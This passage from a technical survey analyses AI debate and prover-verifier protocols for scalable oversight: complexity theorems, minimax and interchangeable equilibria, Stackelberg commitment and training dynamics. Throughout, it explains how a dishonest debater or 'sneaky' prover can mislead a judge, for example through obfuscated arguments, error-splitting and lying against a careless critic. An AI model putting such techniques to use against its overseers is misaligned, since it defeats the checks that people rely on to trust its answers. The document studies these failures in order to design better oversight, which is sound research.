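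They also give a recipe in formal logic. A debater defending a false claim F chooses an unrelated statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F. If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Exactly one assertion is therefore false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which, because each is equally likely to be the false one. The debater can then split each assertion in the same way with new statements, until any particular step is very unlikely to be the false one.

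The prime-counting debate is also vulnerable when the debaters can't count exactly. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who can count the primes in small ranges but only estimate the number in large ones. A liar who adds k to a known total can split the excess evenly between the two halves of the range. Each half is then wrong by only k/2 on average, which is hard to notice given the uncertainty of the estimate. After enough halvings, the debate will probably reach a small range where the liar's count is correct.

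Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a close relative of NP in which the checker may use randomness and occasionally err. In practice, the debaters have to be able to write out the whole argument, which reduces debate's theoretical reach from exponentially large trees of reasoning to arguments of a manageable length. The human judge still needs to read only a small part of the argument.

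### Limiting the honest side's computing power

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a guarantee for tasks that a person could check by following a procedure of T steps, some of which call for human judgment. The honest side must meet the thresholds c for true claims (completeness) and s for false ones (soundness) in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

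The simplest version assumes that human judgments are perfectly consistent. Alice writes out all T steps of the procedure, predicting what a person would say wherever it asks for a judgment. Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the verifier checks it, asking a real person at most once. An honest Bob can find a mistake by carrying out the procedure himself and comparing the results, which takes only slightly more than T steps. Vastly more computing doesn't help a dishonest opponent, because a false answer still requires a false step among the T steps. The honest side always wins, so c = 1 and s = 0. Honest play is therefore part of an equilibrium, whatever one thinks of cross-examination in general.

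Human judgments vary, and the main theorem allows for this. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, which must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice has to state the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in a given study, say 3/4. To decide how the procedure continues, Alice and Bob are each supposed to pick a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part. The result is random as long as one of them did pick at random, so neither can fix the outcome alone. Bob may stop the debate and dispute the 3/4. The verifier then asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her figure.

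Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long procedure. The theorem therefore assumes a limit K on the procedure's sensitivity, meaning that if every human probability changes by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by at most Kδ. Under this assumption, the protocol achieves completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Because a win isn't certain, this guarantee doesn't by itself make honesty dominant.

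The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with T, so if K is fixed it stays the same however long the procedure is. That number can still be large. To settle a dispute, the verifier must estimate a probability to within a fraction of a percentage point, and the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million human judgments when K = 1. Those constants were evidently chosen to make a proof work, and the version that the team checked with the proof assistant Lean uses different ones. The theorem therefore shows how the number of judgments scales, but is little help in estimating how many a training run would need.

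Doubly-efficient debate partly addresses the objection that debate assumes equally able models, since it allows the dishonest side to be far stronger. But the honest side must predict human judgments very accurately and be able to produce the whole procedure in a form people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why the second condition may fail. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that let it answer quickly, while a version of its reasoning that people could follow might be too long to write down.

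If Alice writes her short version and expands only the steps that Bob disputes, the factoring problem returns, because she can write a short version full of claims that neither of them can check. The 2024 post considers letting Bob set a trap: he multiplies two primes that he knows and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the result. If she claims to know which range contains a factor, he can show that she doesn't. This works only if Bob can make up problems that look just like the disputed one and whose answers he knows, and the post gives an example from cryptography in which he can't. Two later protocols, prover-estimator debate and fractional block sensitivity debate, are meant to make this kind of expansion safe under other assumptions.

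### From the theorem to self-play

An appendix to the 2023 paper restates the theorem in terms of games. For each question, the verifier defines a zero-sum game in which the strategies are all possible programs and Alice's payoff is the probability of a "yes" verdict. The debater on the correct side then has an efficient strategy that guarantees a payoff of at least c for Alice or 1 − s for Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this justifies the safety of training by self-play, because the debater on the correct side always receives the larger expected payoff.

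The theorem guarantees the larger payoff only to a debater who uses the honest strategy, and a debater in training may have the correct side without yet knowing how to defend it. Suppose that the correct answer is no, that Alice's transcript has 1,000 steps with one mistake, and that Bob has so far learned only to pick a step at random. An honest strategy would win every time, but Bob wins one debate in a thousand. In the other 999, the training algorithm rewards Alice for a false transcript. Bob can learn from his rare win and may improve quickly, but the theorem doesn't establish how long this will take or what Alice will have learned by then.

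Even a debater that has learned the honest strategy may abandon it if lying gets a higher reward against a careless critic, as in the answerer-critic game. The theorem also treats each question separately, while a trained model must use the same weights for all of them. The model might play well on every question in the training set and still fail on a new one.

A weak Bob would also matter after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a use in which no person judges the final debates and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. His silence is good evidence for her answer only if he has learned to find mistakes.

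The theorem does remove one obstacle to successful training. If honest play required more computing than any model has, no learning algorithm could produce it, but the theorem shows that polynomial time is enough for the problems it covers. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* claims roughly this much. It acknowledges that a debate protocol cannot guarantee that the trained AI will behave as intended, and says the theorems are useful as rigorous evidence for choosing one training set-up over another.

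Even a limit on computing time models a trained network only roughly, because it allows a debater to use any program that runs fast enough, including programs that training would never produce. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open question whether other ways of modelling limited reasoning would give debate different equilibria.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. For questions of n bits, the paper proves that the problems a judge can settle by reading on the order of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that may depend on n but not on the particular question. The judge therefore needs to read very little to settle almost any problem that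 debate can settle efficiently.

The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. A polynomial-time judge is equivalent to a circuit of m simple logic gates, where m is polynomial in n. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes down the value of every gate when the circuit runs on that debate, and Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. A new judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m bits, and the values of that gate and its two inputs, for a total of log₂ m + 3 bits.

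No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach fewer than 2^k positions across all the values those bits could take. So if the right answer can depend on any of the n bits in the question, the judge has to read at least about log₂ n of them. Choosing at random where to look reduces this number by at most about three, even if the judge may err a third of the time.

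For a question of a million bits, the paper gives a lower limit of log₂ n, or around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Its construction needs log₂ m + 3 queries, where m is the number of gates in the judge's circuit, which comes to 43 if the circuit has n² gates. That is still very few, but each query reads only one bit, and a person asked whether a study has a serious flaw has to read much more than that. The construction also relies on Alice listing the circuit's gates, which she could not do for a human judge. The paper leaves as an open problem how the count changes when the judge is a person or an opaque neural network.

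The 2026 theorem returns to the 2018 assumptions of all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no errors. The debaters need unlimited computing power for the initial debate, but not for the cross-examination added after it, because a debater can work through the judge's circuit and find a false gate in polynomial time. If the initial debate contains an obfuscated argument, the honest debater may lose under the judge's rules, and Alice can then report every gate correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic amount of reading is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power.

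## Zero-sum debates: the minimax theorem and interchangeable equilibria

The complexity theorems describe debates between optimal players. In many games, the best strategy for one player depends on what the other does, so "optimal" has no clear meaning. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928) proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, gives the word an exact meaning in two-player zero-sum games.

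### The minimax theorem

Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, introduces the theorem with rock-paper-scissors. A player who has to announce a move in advance will always lose. A player who only has to announce probabilities can choose one third for each move, and an opponent who knows this gains nothing from it. The minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies:

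max_a min_b u(a, b) = min_b max_a u(a, b).

Here a and b are *mixed strategies*, meaning probability distributions over a player's strategies, and u(a, b) is Alice's average payoff. On the left, Alice commits to her probabilities first, and Bob then picks the reply that minimizes her payoff. On the right, Bob commits first. A player can't do worse by going second, because it can still play whatever it would have played going first, so the left side is never larger than the right. The two sides are equal by the minimax theorem.

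Their common number is the *value* of the game. Alice has a strategy that guarantees her at least the value whatever Bob does, and Bob has one that holds her to at most the value. In a zero-sum game, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both players use such strategies. Rock-paper-scissors has value 0 if a win counts 1 and a loss −1. The answerer-critic game has value 0.9.

Roughgarden's proof starts from the fact that the second player never needs to randomize, because one of its ordinary strategies does at least as well as any mixture. Alice then chooses probabilities that make the smallest of finitely many average payoffs as large as possible. This optimization problem is a linear program. Bob's problem is its "dual", and a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value.

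### Mixing and matching

A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but a short argument, which appears in *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023), shows that they all give the same payoffs and that players can combine them freely. Suppose that (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) are both equilibria. Then

u(a₁, b₁) ≥ u(a₂, b₁) ≥ u(a₂, b₂) ≥ u(a₁, b₂) ≥ u(a₁, b₁).

Each step holds because one player has no reason to switch. Alice can't gain by replacing a₁ with a₂ while Bob plays b₁, and Bob, who wants to minimize u, can't gain by replacing b₂ with b₁ while Alice plays a₂. The other two steps are the same with the equilibria exchanged. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal.

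The pair (a₁, b₂) is also an equilibrium. Against b₂, Alice can get at most u(a₂, b₂), and a₁ gets her exactly that. Against a₁, Bob can push her payoff no lower than u(a₁, b₁), and b₂ pushes it exactly that low. So neither player gains by switching.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives a coordination game in which this fails. Two players each choose one of two options. If they match, each gets 1, and if they don't, each loses 10. The players could be a helpful prover and a verifier choosing between two notations for proofs. Both using the first notation is an equilibrium, and so is both using the second, but if the prover follows one equilibrium and the verifier follows the other, each loses 10. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a coin to choose and loses 4.5 on average, so payoffs also differ between equilibria. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) had already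 pointed out that this can happen in games in general.

Equilibria in zero-sum debate are interchangeable, so if two training runs each reached an equilibrium, a developer could pair Alice from one with Bob from the other and still have an equilibrium. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), which studies how to guard targets against an attacker, describes the same situation as having "effectively no equilibrium selection problem". Equilibria in prover-verifier games aren't interchangeable in general, because the prover and verifier are rewarded for the same outcome when the claim is true.

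### From a gap in values to an error rate

The earlier argument about c and s also applies when Alice is wrong only some of the time. Suppose she answers a yes-or-no question and then debates Bob about her answer. Let V be the value of the debate to her after the right answer. Assume that V is at least c on every question, and that after a wrong answer Bob can hold her payoff to at most s, with c greater than s.

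If Alice answers wrongly with probability δ, Bob can hold her average payoff to (1 − δ)V + δs by playing his best strategy after whichever answer he hears. But she could secure V by always answering correctly and arguing well. In equilibrium, therefore,

V ≤ (1 − δ)V + δs, which means δ(V − s) ≤ 0.

Since V is greater than s, δ must be zero. No equilibrium contains any wrong answers, not even as an occasional gamble.

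The main theorem in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives such a gap, with c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, if Alice can choose which side to argue. The game in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues includes this choice, since the first player opens by claiming either that the statement is true or that it is false.

Trained debaters will at best be close to an equilibrium. Suppose that neither can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy, on average over the questions in use. Write V̄ for the average of V over these questions, and δ for the overall share of wrong answers. Alice could get V̄ by being right every time, so she must already be getting at least V̄ − ε. Bob could hold her to V̄ − δ(c − s), so she must be getting at most ε more than that. Together,

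V̄ − ε ≤ V̄ − δ(c − s) + ε, so δ ≤ 2ε/(c − s).

With c = 3/5, s = 2/5 and ε = 0.01, the error rate is at most 0.02/0.2, or 10%.

The factor of two comes from allowing both players to be slightly short of their best. In the answerer-critic game, where c is 0.9 and s is 0.1, the same ε gives a limit of 2.5%. The players can reach this limit if the answerer lies in 2.5% of debates and the critic is careful in five out of nine. The answerer then wins 89% of the time. It could win 90% by never lying, and the critic could hold it to 88% by always being careful, so each player is exactly 0.01 short of its best.

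This is a simple form of the claim in Buhl and colleagues' safety case that approximate global equilibria contain few mistakes. It also shows how close to equilibrium training has to get. With a gap of 0.2, an ε of 0.1 allows every answer to be wrong. Just measuring a win rate to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 debates, and ε bounds the gain from the best available switch in strategy, which may be one that nobody has tried.

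A wider gap lowers the limit. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates raises a 60% chance of winning to roughly 99%, which lowers the limit for ε = 0.01 from 10% to about 2%. However, the judge then has about 130 times as much work.

The limit also applies only to the average. If one kind of question makes up a thousandth of the total, Alice could get all of those questions wrong and lose as little as 0.0002 in average payoff. Li and colleagues offer a guarantee for each question, which rules out questions where lying is the better policy. Even with that guarantee, a debater could ignore a rare kind of question and lose very little average reward.

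### Equal payoffs, different strategies

None of this helps if the gap is zero, as it is when a judge is so easily misled that a skilled debater does equally well with the right answer and the wrong one. The game still has a value, and every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, but Alice may answer correctly in one equilibrium and wrongly in another.

Even when all equilibria are honest, the critic's behavior can differ a lot between them. In the answerer-critic game, no equilibrium contains lying, and lying beats honesty only when q, the probability that the critic is careful, is below 1/9. Against an honest answerer, the critic does equally well whatever q is. The equilibria are therefore exactly the pairs in which the answerer is always honest and q has any value from 1/9 to 1.

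A lie would win 10% of the time at one end of this range, where the critic is always careful, and 90% of the time at the other, where the critic is careful in one debate out of nine. The payoffs are identical, so a developer can't tell from win rates alone which critic training has produced. The difference would matter if the developer later used the critic to check another model that does lie. It also matters for the answerer's own training, since lying doesn't lower the answerer's payoff at q = 1/9.

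### When optimal argument favours the truth

Kovařík and Carey use the value of a game to work out which answers optimal debaters would give. In their fact-revealing debate, the correct answer is a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability. The debaters name their answers at the same time and then take turns revealing N facts each, with a random draw deciding who starts. The judge updates correctly on each fact, but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to show. A debater's score rises as the judge's final belief gets closer to its own answer and further from the opponent's, and the two scores add up to zero.

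Once both debaters have answered, the argument that follows is a zero-sum game with a value, so they can choose their answers as though each pair of answers immediately yielded that value. During the argument, the debater who gave the higher answer pushes the judge's belief up and the other pushes it down. Let L be where the belief ends if the debater pushing down speaks last, and H where it ends if the debater pushing up does. Speaking last never hurts, so L is at most H. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are all the numbers from L to H. Every answer in that range has the same expected payoff, and any answer outside it does worse.

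Optimal debaters are thus sure to tell the truth only if L and H both equal the true answer. This holds when each debater has enough turns to reveal everything relevant, but can fail badly otherwise.

In one failing case, the question is whether an odd number of 11 switches are on. All 11 are on, so the true answer is 1, for "yes". Each debater may reveal five facts. The judge starts out believing that each switch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being on, so it always expects unseen switches to be off. After seeing one switch that is on, it is almost certain that the total is odd, and after seeing two, it is almost certain that the total is even. The last speaker can therefore choose which of these the judge ends up believing, by revealing either one more switch or something irrelevant. L is below 0.01 and H is above 0.99, so nearly every possible answer is optimal.

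The example is extreme because the judge initially gave such a world a tiny probability. Kovařík and Carey's main test uses the worst possible world, and they suggest that this kind of failure could become normal if the judge's initial beliefs were biased. A well-informed judge also does badly, but in a different way. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge's belief stays at one half until it has seen all 11, and ten arguments can't reveal them all. One half is then the only optimal answer, and it is always wrong by one half.

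Kovařík and Carey propose checking how much the outcome depends on who speaks last. If it depends heavily on this, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. This check would catch the first version of the switches but not the second, where speaking order makes no difference and the answer is still useless.

Debate does better in their model when each fact is independent evidence about the answer. Independent evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, which represents a probability p as log(p/(1 − p)). Each debater then reveals its strongest evidence first, speaking order stops mattering, and there is a single optimal answer. That answer is close to the truth if the evidence left out is balanced or weak, but it can be far off otherwise. For example, a claim might start at 50%, with ten arguments of strength 1 for it and three of strength 2 against it. If each side may make three arguments,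 the judge ends at 3 − 6 = −3, or about 5%, while all the evidence together gives 10 − 6 = 4, or about 98%.

### Free randomization

The minimax theorem requires that players can randomize over complete strategies. If players of rock-paper-scissors had to pick a fixed move, whoever committed first would lose, and the game would have no value and no equilibrium.

The same can happen to models whose behaviour depends on continuous weights. Suppose Alice has one weight x and Bob has one weight y, both between 0 and 1, and her payoff is (x − y)². If Alice commits first, Bob copies her weight and she gets 0. If Bob commits first, he does best to choose ½, and she gets ¼ by choosing 0 or 1. So no fixed pair of weights is an equilibrium. But if Alice can toss a coin to choose between 0 and 1, she gets at least ¼ on average whatever Bob does, and the game has a value again.

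For debaters that are neural networks, randomizing in this sense means keeping several networks and drawing one before each debate. Averaging their weights isn't a substitute, just as Alice can't replace her coin toss with x = ½. A single network can sample its words at random, but it can produce only the mixtures that its weights can express. Irving and colleagues wrote about Nash equilibria instead of optimal play for a related reason, because limiting a model's capacity can make a game with perfect information behave like one with imperfect information.

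Cross-examination has the same limit. To randomize over complete strategies, all copies of a debater would have to share a secret random draw, a difficulty that Barnes and colleagues illustrated with team rock-paper-scissors.

The proof that equilibria are interchangeable doesn't depend on randomization, because its four inequalities hold for any set of strategies. So two equilibria between networks of a fixed size would still give equal payoffs. But without free randomization, an equilibrium may not exist.

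The theorem also requires that the players have finitely many strategies, or a technical condition in place of that limit. For example, a game has no value if each player names a whole number and the larger number wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2025 definition by giving each debater a finite set of strategies.

### Scores that don't cancel out

Developers might want to use scores that aren't zero-sum, for example to reward both debaters when a debate is informative. Kovařík and Carey warn that if both are rewarded when both answers seem good, each has a reason to keep quiet about the other's mistakes. Letting debaters grade each other would be worse. Each debater's payoff would then depend only on what the other does, as in another of Nash's examples. Every pair of strategies in that example is an equilibrium, so the equilibria are interchangeable, but their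 payoffs range from 0 to 1.

A small change to the answerer-critic game can also do damage. Suppose a developer deducts 0.09 from the critic's score each time it is careful, to discourage long critiques. Being careful against an honest answerer now only lowers the critic's score, so the critic becomes lazy, and the answerer then does better by lying. In the only equilibrium, the answerer lies in 10% of debates and the critic is careful in one out of nine. At that rate of lying, being careful gains the critic 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which exactly offsets the deduction. Nine in ten lies succeed, and the answerer's average score is 0.9, the same as when it was always honest.

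Paying the deducted 0.09 to the answerer would make the game zero-sum again, but it wouldn't stop the lying. The payment depends only on what the critic does, so it changes neither player's best responses. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* also relates its games to zero-sum ones to show that their equilibria are interchangeable. In the answerer-critic game, the deduction breaks a different assumption, that one critic strategy can be best against both right and wrong answers. The critic should be lazy if the answer is right and careful if it is wrong, but it has to choose before it knows whether the answer is right.

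## Who commits first: Nash and Stackelberg versions of the same protocol

In the answerer-critic game, when the critic lost 0.09 from its score each time it was careful, the answerer lied in 10% of debates in equilibrium. The developer could instead fix the critic's behaviour in advance so that it is careful in 12% of debates. If the answerer knows that this won't change, it is always honest, because lying wins 1 − 0.9 × 0.12 = 89.2% of the time and honesty wins 90%. The critic then scores 0.1 − 0.09 × 0.12 = 0.0892 on average, barely less than the 0.09 it got in equilibrium.

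Someone has to hold the critic to its strategy, because otherwise it would go back to being lazy and the lying would return.

The player who commits first is the *leader*. The *follower* observes the commitment and plays a best response. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader chooses the strategy that maximizes its payoff given how the follower will respond, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each player takes the other's strategy as fixed.

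### What a leader can gain

Commitment can also raise the leader's own payoff. The numbers in the table below come from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), and they fit a verifier that either checks or skims a proof. Checking lowers the verifier's payoff by 1, and a careful proof raises it by 2 compared with a sloppy one. The prover prefers to be careful if the verifier checks and sloppy if it skims. The table lists the verifier's payoff first.

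| | Sloppy prover | Careful prover |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier skims | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Verifier checks | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the verifier skims, because it gets 1 more by skimming than by checking, whatever the prover does. The prover expects this and is sloppy, so each gets 1. If the verifier can commit to checking, the prover does better by being careful, and the verifier gets 2. A non-binding promise to check would change nothing, because the verifier would still gain by skimming.

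The verifier can do better still by committing to a probability. If it checks with probability c, a careful prover gets c and a sloppy one gets 1 − c, so the prover is careful whenever c is above one half. The verifier then gets 3 − c, which is 2.49 at c = 0.51 and approaches 2.5 as c falls toward one half. This works only if the prover knows the probability but not which proofs the verifier will check. If it also knew which proofs, it would be sloppy on the others, and the verifier could get no more than 2.

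von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that a leader who may commit to probabilities gets equilibrium payoffs at least as high as its Nash payoffs.

### One strategy for every opponent

In a finite zero-sum game where players can randomize freely, committing first neither helps nor hurts the leader. By the minimax theorem, the leader's best commitments are the same as its Nash strategies.

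The follower's behaviour can still depend on whether the leader commits first. If the 0.09 deducted from the critic goes to the answerer, the game is zero-sum, and the critic gains nothing by committing. But if the critic commits to being careful slightly more than one time in nine, the answerer is honest, whereas in the Nash equilibrium it lies 10% of the time. The developer gains a good deal from this commitment, and the critic's payoff barely falls.

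Order also affects payoffs when each side must play a single strategy from a limited class. Suppose a verifier can inspect only one step of a 100-step proof, and every false proof has exactly one false step. A verifier that moves second always wins, because it can be chosen to inspect the false step. If the verifier moves first, it always loses, because the prover can put the false step among the 99 that the verifier doesn't inspect.

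If both sides can randomize, it doesn't matter who commits first. A verifier that picks which step to check at random catches any false proof 1% of the time, and a prover that places its false step at random limits every verifier to that same 1%. The minimax theorem turns "for every prover there is a verifier that catches it" into "there is a single verifier that catches every prover", but only if "every prover" includes every randomized mixture of provers. Against the worst mixture, even the best verifier catches the false proof just 1% of the time.

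The resulting mixture may also be too large to use. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, limit how large it has to be. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let c be the number of pure (non-random) strategies open to the opponent. Then a player can get within ε of the value of the game by choosing uniformly from a list of k pure strategies, where repeats are allowed and

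k ≥ ln(c) / (2ε²).

The proof uses a list of k strategies drawn at random from an optimal mixture. Against any one opponent strategy, the chance that the list's average payoff falls short of the value by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). When k is larger than the bound, this probability is less than 1/c, so the expected number of opponent strategies that cause such a shortfall is less than one. There must therefore be some list for which no opponent strategy causes one.

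The logarithm keeps the bound far below c, but c can be enormous. Lipton and Young apply the bound to circuits that classify n-bit strings, and the same reasoning covers small verifiers that tell valid proofs from invalid ones. Suppose that for every mixture of valid and invalid proofs, some small verifier classifies at least 60% correctly. Then there is a list of small verifiers whose majority vote is right about every proof. With a margin of δ over one half, the list needs about n ln(2)/(2δ²) verifiers. For proofs of 1,000 characters at eight bits each, that is roughly 277,000 verifiers at 60% accuracy (δ = 0.1) and about 17,000 at 90% (δ = 0.4).

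A judge made of 277,000 verifiers is no longer weak in any useful sense, and the theorem gives no method for finding them. The general bound can't be lowered much either. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* proves that for some games, near-optimal strategies need lists of this size, up to a constant factor.

A shared source of randomness does not avoid this. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a pair of strategies and privately recommends one to each player, and neither gains by disobeying. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026) proves that with N strategies per player, the mediator needs on the order of log²N/ε⁴ pairs in the worst case, even in zero-sum games. This is as many as one gets by combining every entry on one of the two long lists with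 every entry on the other. A short record of past games therefore can't, in general, certify that training has brought the players close to such an equilibrium.

### A verifier that ignores the prover

Prover-verifier games aren't zero-sum, so the order in which players commit to strategies can matter even when they can randomize freely. Anil and colleagues analyze eight versions of their game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and in when the players learn which problem they face.

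A small version of their game shows why simultaneous choice is not enough. Half of all claims are true. The prover can attach a proof only to a true claim, and otherwise it sends a blank message. The first number is the verifier's chance of being right, and the second is its chance of accepting the claim, which is what the prover wants.

| | Prover proves every true claim | Prover always sends a blank |
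|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts only proofs | 1, ½ | ½, 0 |
| Verifier ignores messages and tosses a coin | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

The top-left pair is complete and sound, and is a Nash equilibrium. The verifier is never wrong, and a prover that switched to blanks would lose the acceptances it has. But the bottom-right pair is also a Nash equilibrium. Blanks carry no information, so the verifier can't do better than guessing at random. Since the verifier doesn't read the prover's messages, the prover gains nothing by writing proofs. Both would have to change at once to reach the better pair.

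If the verifier leads, it can commit to accepting only proofs. The prover's best response is then to prove every true claim, and the verifier is always right. The bottom-right pair is therefore not a Stackelberg equilibrium when the verifier leads.

Anil and colleagues prove this in general for problems where some verifier in the available class can be both complete and sound. A verifier that errs on any problem has a positive loss, but it could have had zero loss by committing to a complete and sound protocol. Their results for each order of play are as follows.

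| Order of choice | Is a complete and sound pair always an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once, before the problem is known | Yes | No, the verifier may ignore the prover |
| Verifier first, before the problem is known | Yes | Yes |
| Prover first | No | No, the prover may hide what it knows |
| Verifier chooses after seeing the problem | No | No, the verifier can just adopt the constant answer that happens to be right |

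The failure when the prover commits first depends on how the protocol scores the prover. The prover's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the verifier gives to "true". If the prover proves every true claim, a verifier that responds optimally becomes certain that the other claims are false, and the prover's loss on those is infinite. If the prover sends only blanks, the verifier stays at one half and the loss is log 2 on every claim. More generally, a well-calibrated verifier's probabilities average one half whatever the prover does. With that average fixed, the average of −log p is lowest when p never varies, so the prover does best by revealing nothing.

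Under other rules, a prover that commits first need not be a problem, since the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is for a game with that order of play.

Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar verifier-first theorem for a verifier that judges whole solutions. They assume that the prover can use any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, that every problem has both right and wrong solutions, and that the verifier can reach zero loss. In the helpful role, the prover must earn more for any correct solution than for any incorrect one, and more for a more convincing correct solution than for a less convincing one. The same conditions apply to the sneaky role, with "correct" and "incorrect" swapped.

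Suppose the verifier gives some wrong solution a score above zero. The sneaky prover can then use that solution or a more convincing wrong one, so the verifier suffers a loss it could have avoided by committing to a faultless strategy. In a verifier-first equilibrium, the verifier must therefore reject all wrong solutions, and by similar reasoning it accepts the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct. In training, however, a reward that violated the role-first rule worked better than one that satisfied it.

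### Proofs with errors and several provers

Both theorems require a verifier that never errs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the result of Anil and colleagues fails without this requirement. If the verifier may randomize and sometimes accept a false claim, then in some games being a verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a valid proof system. This is partly because the original losses are averages, so a verifier can lower its loss by doing worse on rare problems in order to do better on common ones.

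Their replacement uses worst-case errors and lets the two players exchange several messages. Let e₁ be the highest chance of a wrong verdict on any true claim, and e₀ the highest chance on any false one. The verifier minimizes e₁ + e₀ and the prover minimizes e₁ − e₀. Both players benefit when the verifier accepts true claims, but only the prover benefits when it accepts false ones. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a prover and verifier form a valid proof system exactly when their strategies are an *approximate* Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier leading.

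"Valid" here only requires the verifier's two error rates to add up to less than 1, and the theorem's tolerance is set to match. A verifier that rejects 49% of true claims and accepts 50% of false ones qualifies, so an approximate equilibrium in this sense is only a starting point for a reliable verifier. If the errors were independent from one run to the next, we could bring both error rates down to 1% by running this verifier about 54,000 times on a claim and checking whether its acceptance rate is closer to 51% or 50%.

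In the two-prover version, the verifier cross-examines provers who may agree on a plan and share random numbers beforehand but can't communicate during questioning. The theorem for this version uses a *correlated* Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the provers respond to the verifier as a team. Considering each prover separately wouldn't be enough, because a lie might succeed only if both changed their stories together. With unlimited provers and a polynomial-time verifier, the single-message game of Anil and colleagues can verify problems in NP, the longer exchange those in PSPACE, and the two-prover version those in NEXP.

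Worst-case errors are hard to learn from examples, because the examples may not include the worst claim. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for the true claim and the false claim on which the system does worst. The verifier would then have to commit first, the prover second and the adversary last.

### What commitment means in training

For a model, committing means that its weights stay fixed while the other model adapts. Taken literally, training a verifier as leader would mean training a new prover to convergence after every change to the verifier, and judging the change by the result. Write L(x, y) for the leader's loss, where x stands for the leader's weights and y for the follower's, and y\*(x) for the follower's best response. When the leader changes x, its loss changes at the rate

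∂L/∂x + (∂L/∂y) × (dy\*/dx).

Ordinary gradient training uses only the first term, which treats the follower as fixed. The second term accounts for the follower's response. In a zero-sum game, the second term normally vanishes once the follower is at its best response, because a small change in y then has no first-order effect on the follower's loss, and therefore none on the leader's. In other games, it can reverse the direction of learning.

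Anil and colleagues give an example of this in the game with proofs and blanks, using their logarithmic losses. Suppose the prover currently proves half of the true claims. The blanks then come from the other half and from all the false claims, so a verifier that has learned this gives a blank a one-third chance of being true. If the prover proves slightly more and the verifier's probabilities stay fixed, the prover's loss, added up over one true and one false claim, falls at a rate of log 3, or about 1.1. But when the prover proves more, fewer of the blanks come from true claims. A verifier that keeps adjusting therefore trusts blanks less, which adds 2 to the rate, so the loss rises at about 0.9 instead.

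Under gradient descent, a prover that ignores the verifier's response learns to prove more, and one that anticipates the response learns to prove less. Anil and colleagues prove that the first ends up always proving true claims, provided that it starts with some chance of sending every permitted message and that the verifier learns fast enough. They also prove that the second ends up sending only blanks.

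Taking turns doesn't by itself make either player a leader. Whether the models update simultaneously or alternately, each follows its own gradient with the other's weights held fixed, and both gradients are zero at the same points. Alternation can affect whether training converges. Giving one model several updates for each update of the other brings it closer to a best response, but the slower model's updates still don't account for that response. In the proofs-and-blanks task, Anil and colleagues aimed for a Nash equilibrium and updated the verifier five times for each prover update. Kirchner and colleagues train each new verifier on solutions from earlier provers and then train the prover against it, so the verifier's training accounts for past attacks but not for how the next prover will adapt.

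Hammond and Adam-Day describe a method that includes the response term. It updates the leader much more slowly than the follower and converges locally, with high probability, to the neighbourhood of a Stackelberg equilibrium. The method needs the inverse of a matrix with one entry for every pair of the prover's weights, which is impractical to compute for a large network. An approximation that needs less compute replaces the inverse with the prover's learning rate, but it may fail to converge, and Hammond and Adam-Day use neither version in their experiments.

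### An undertrained follower

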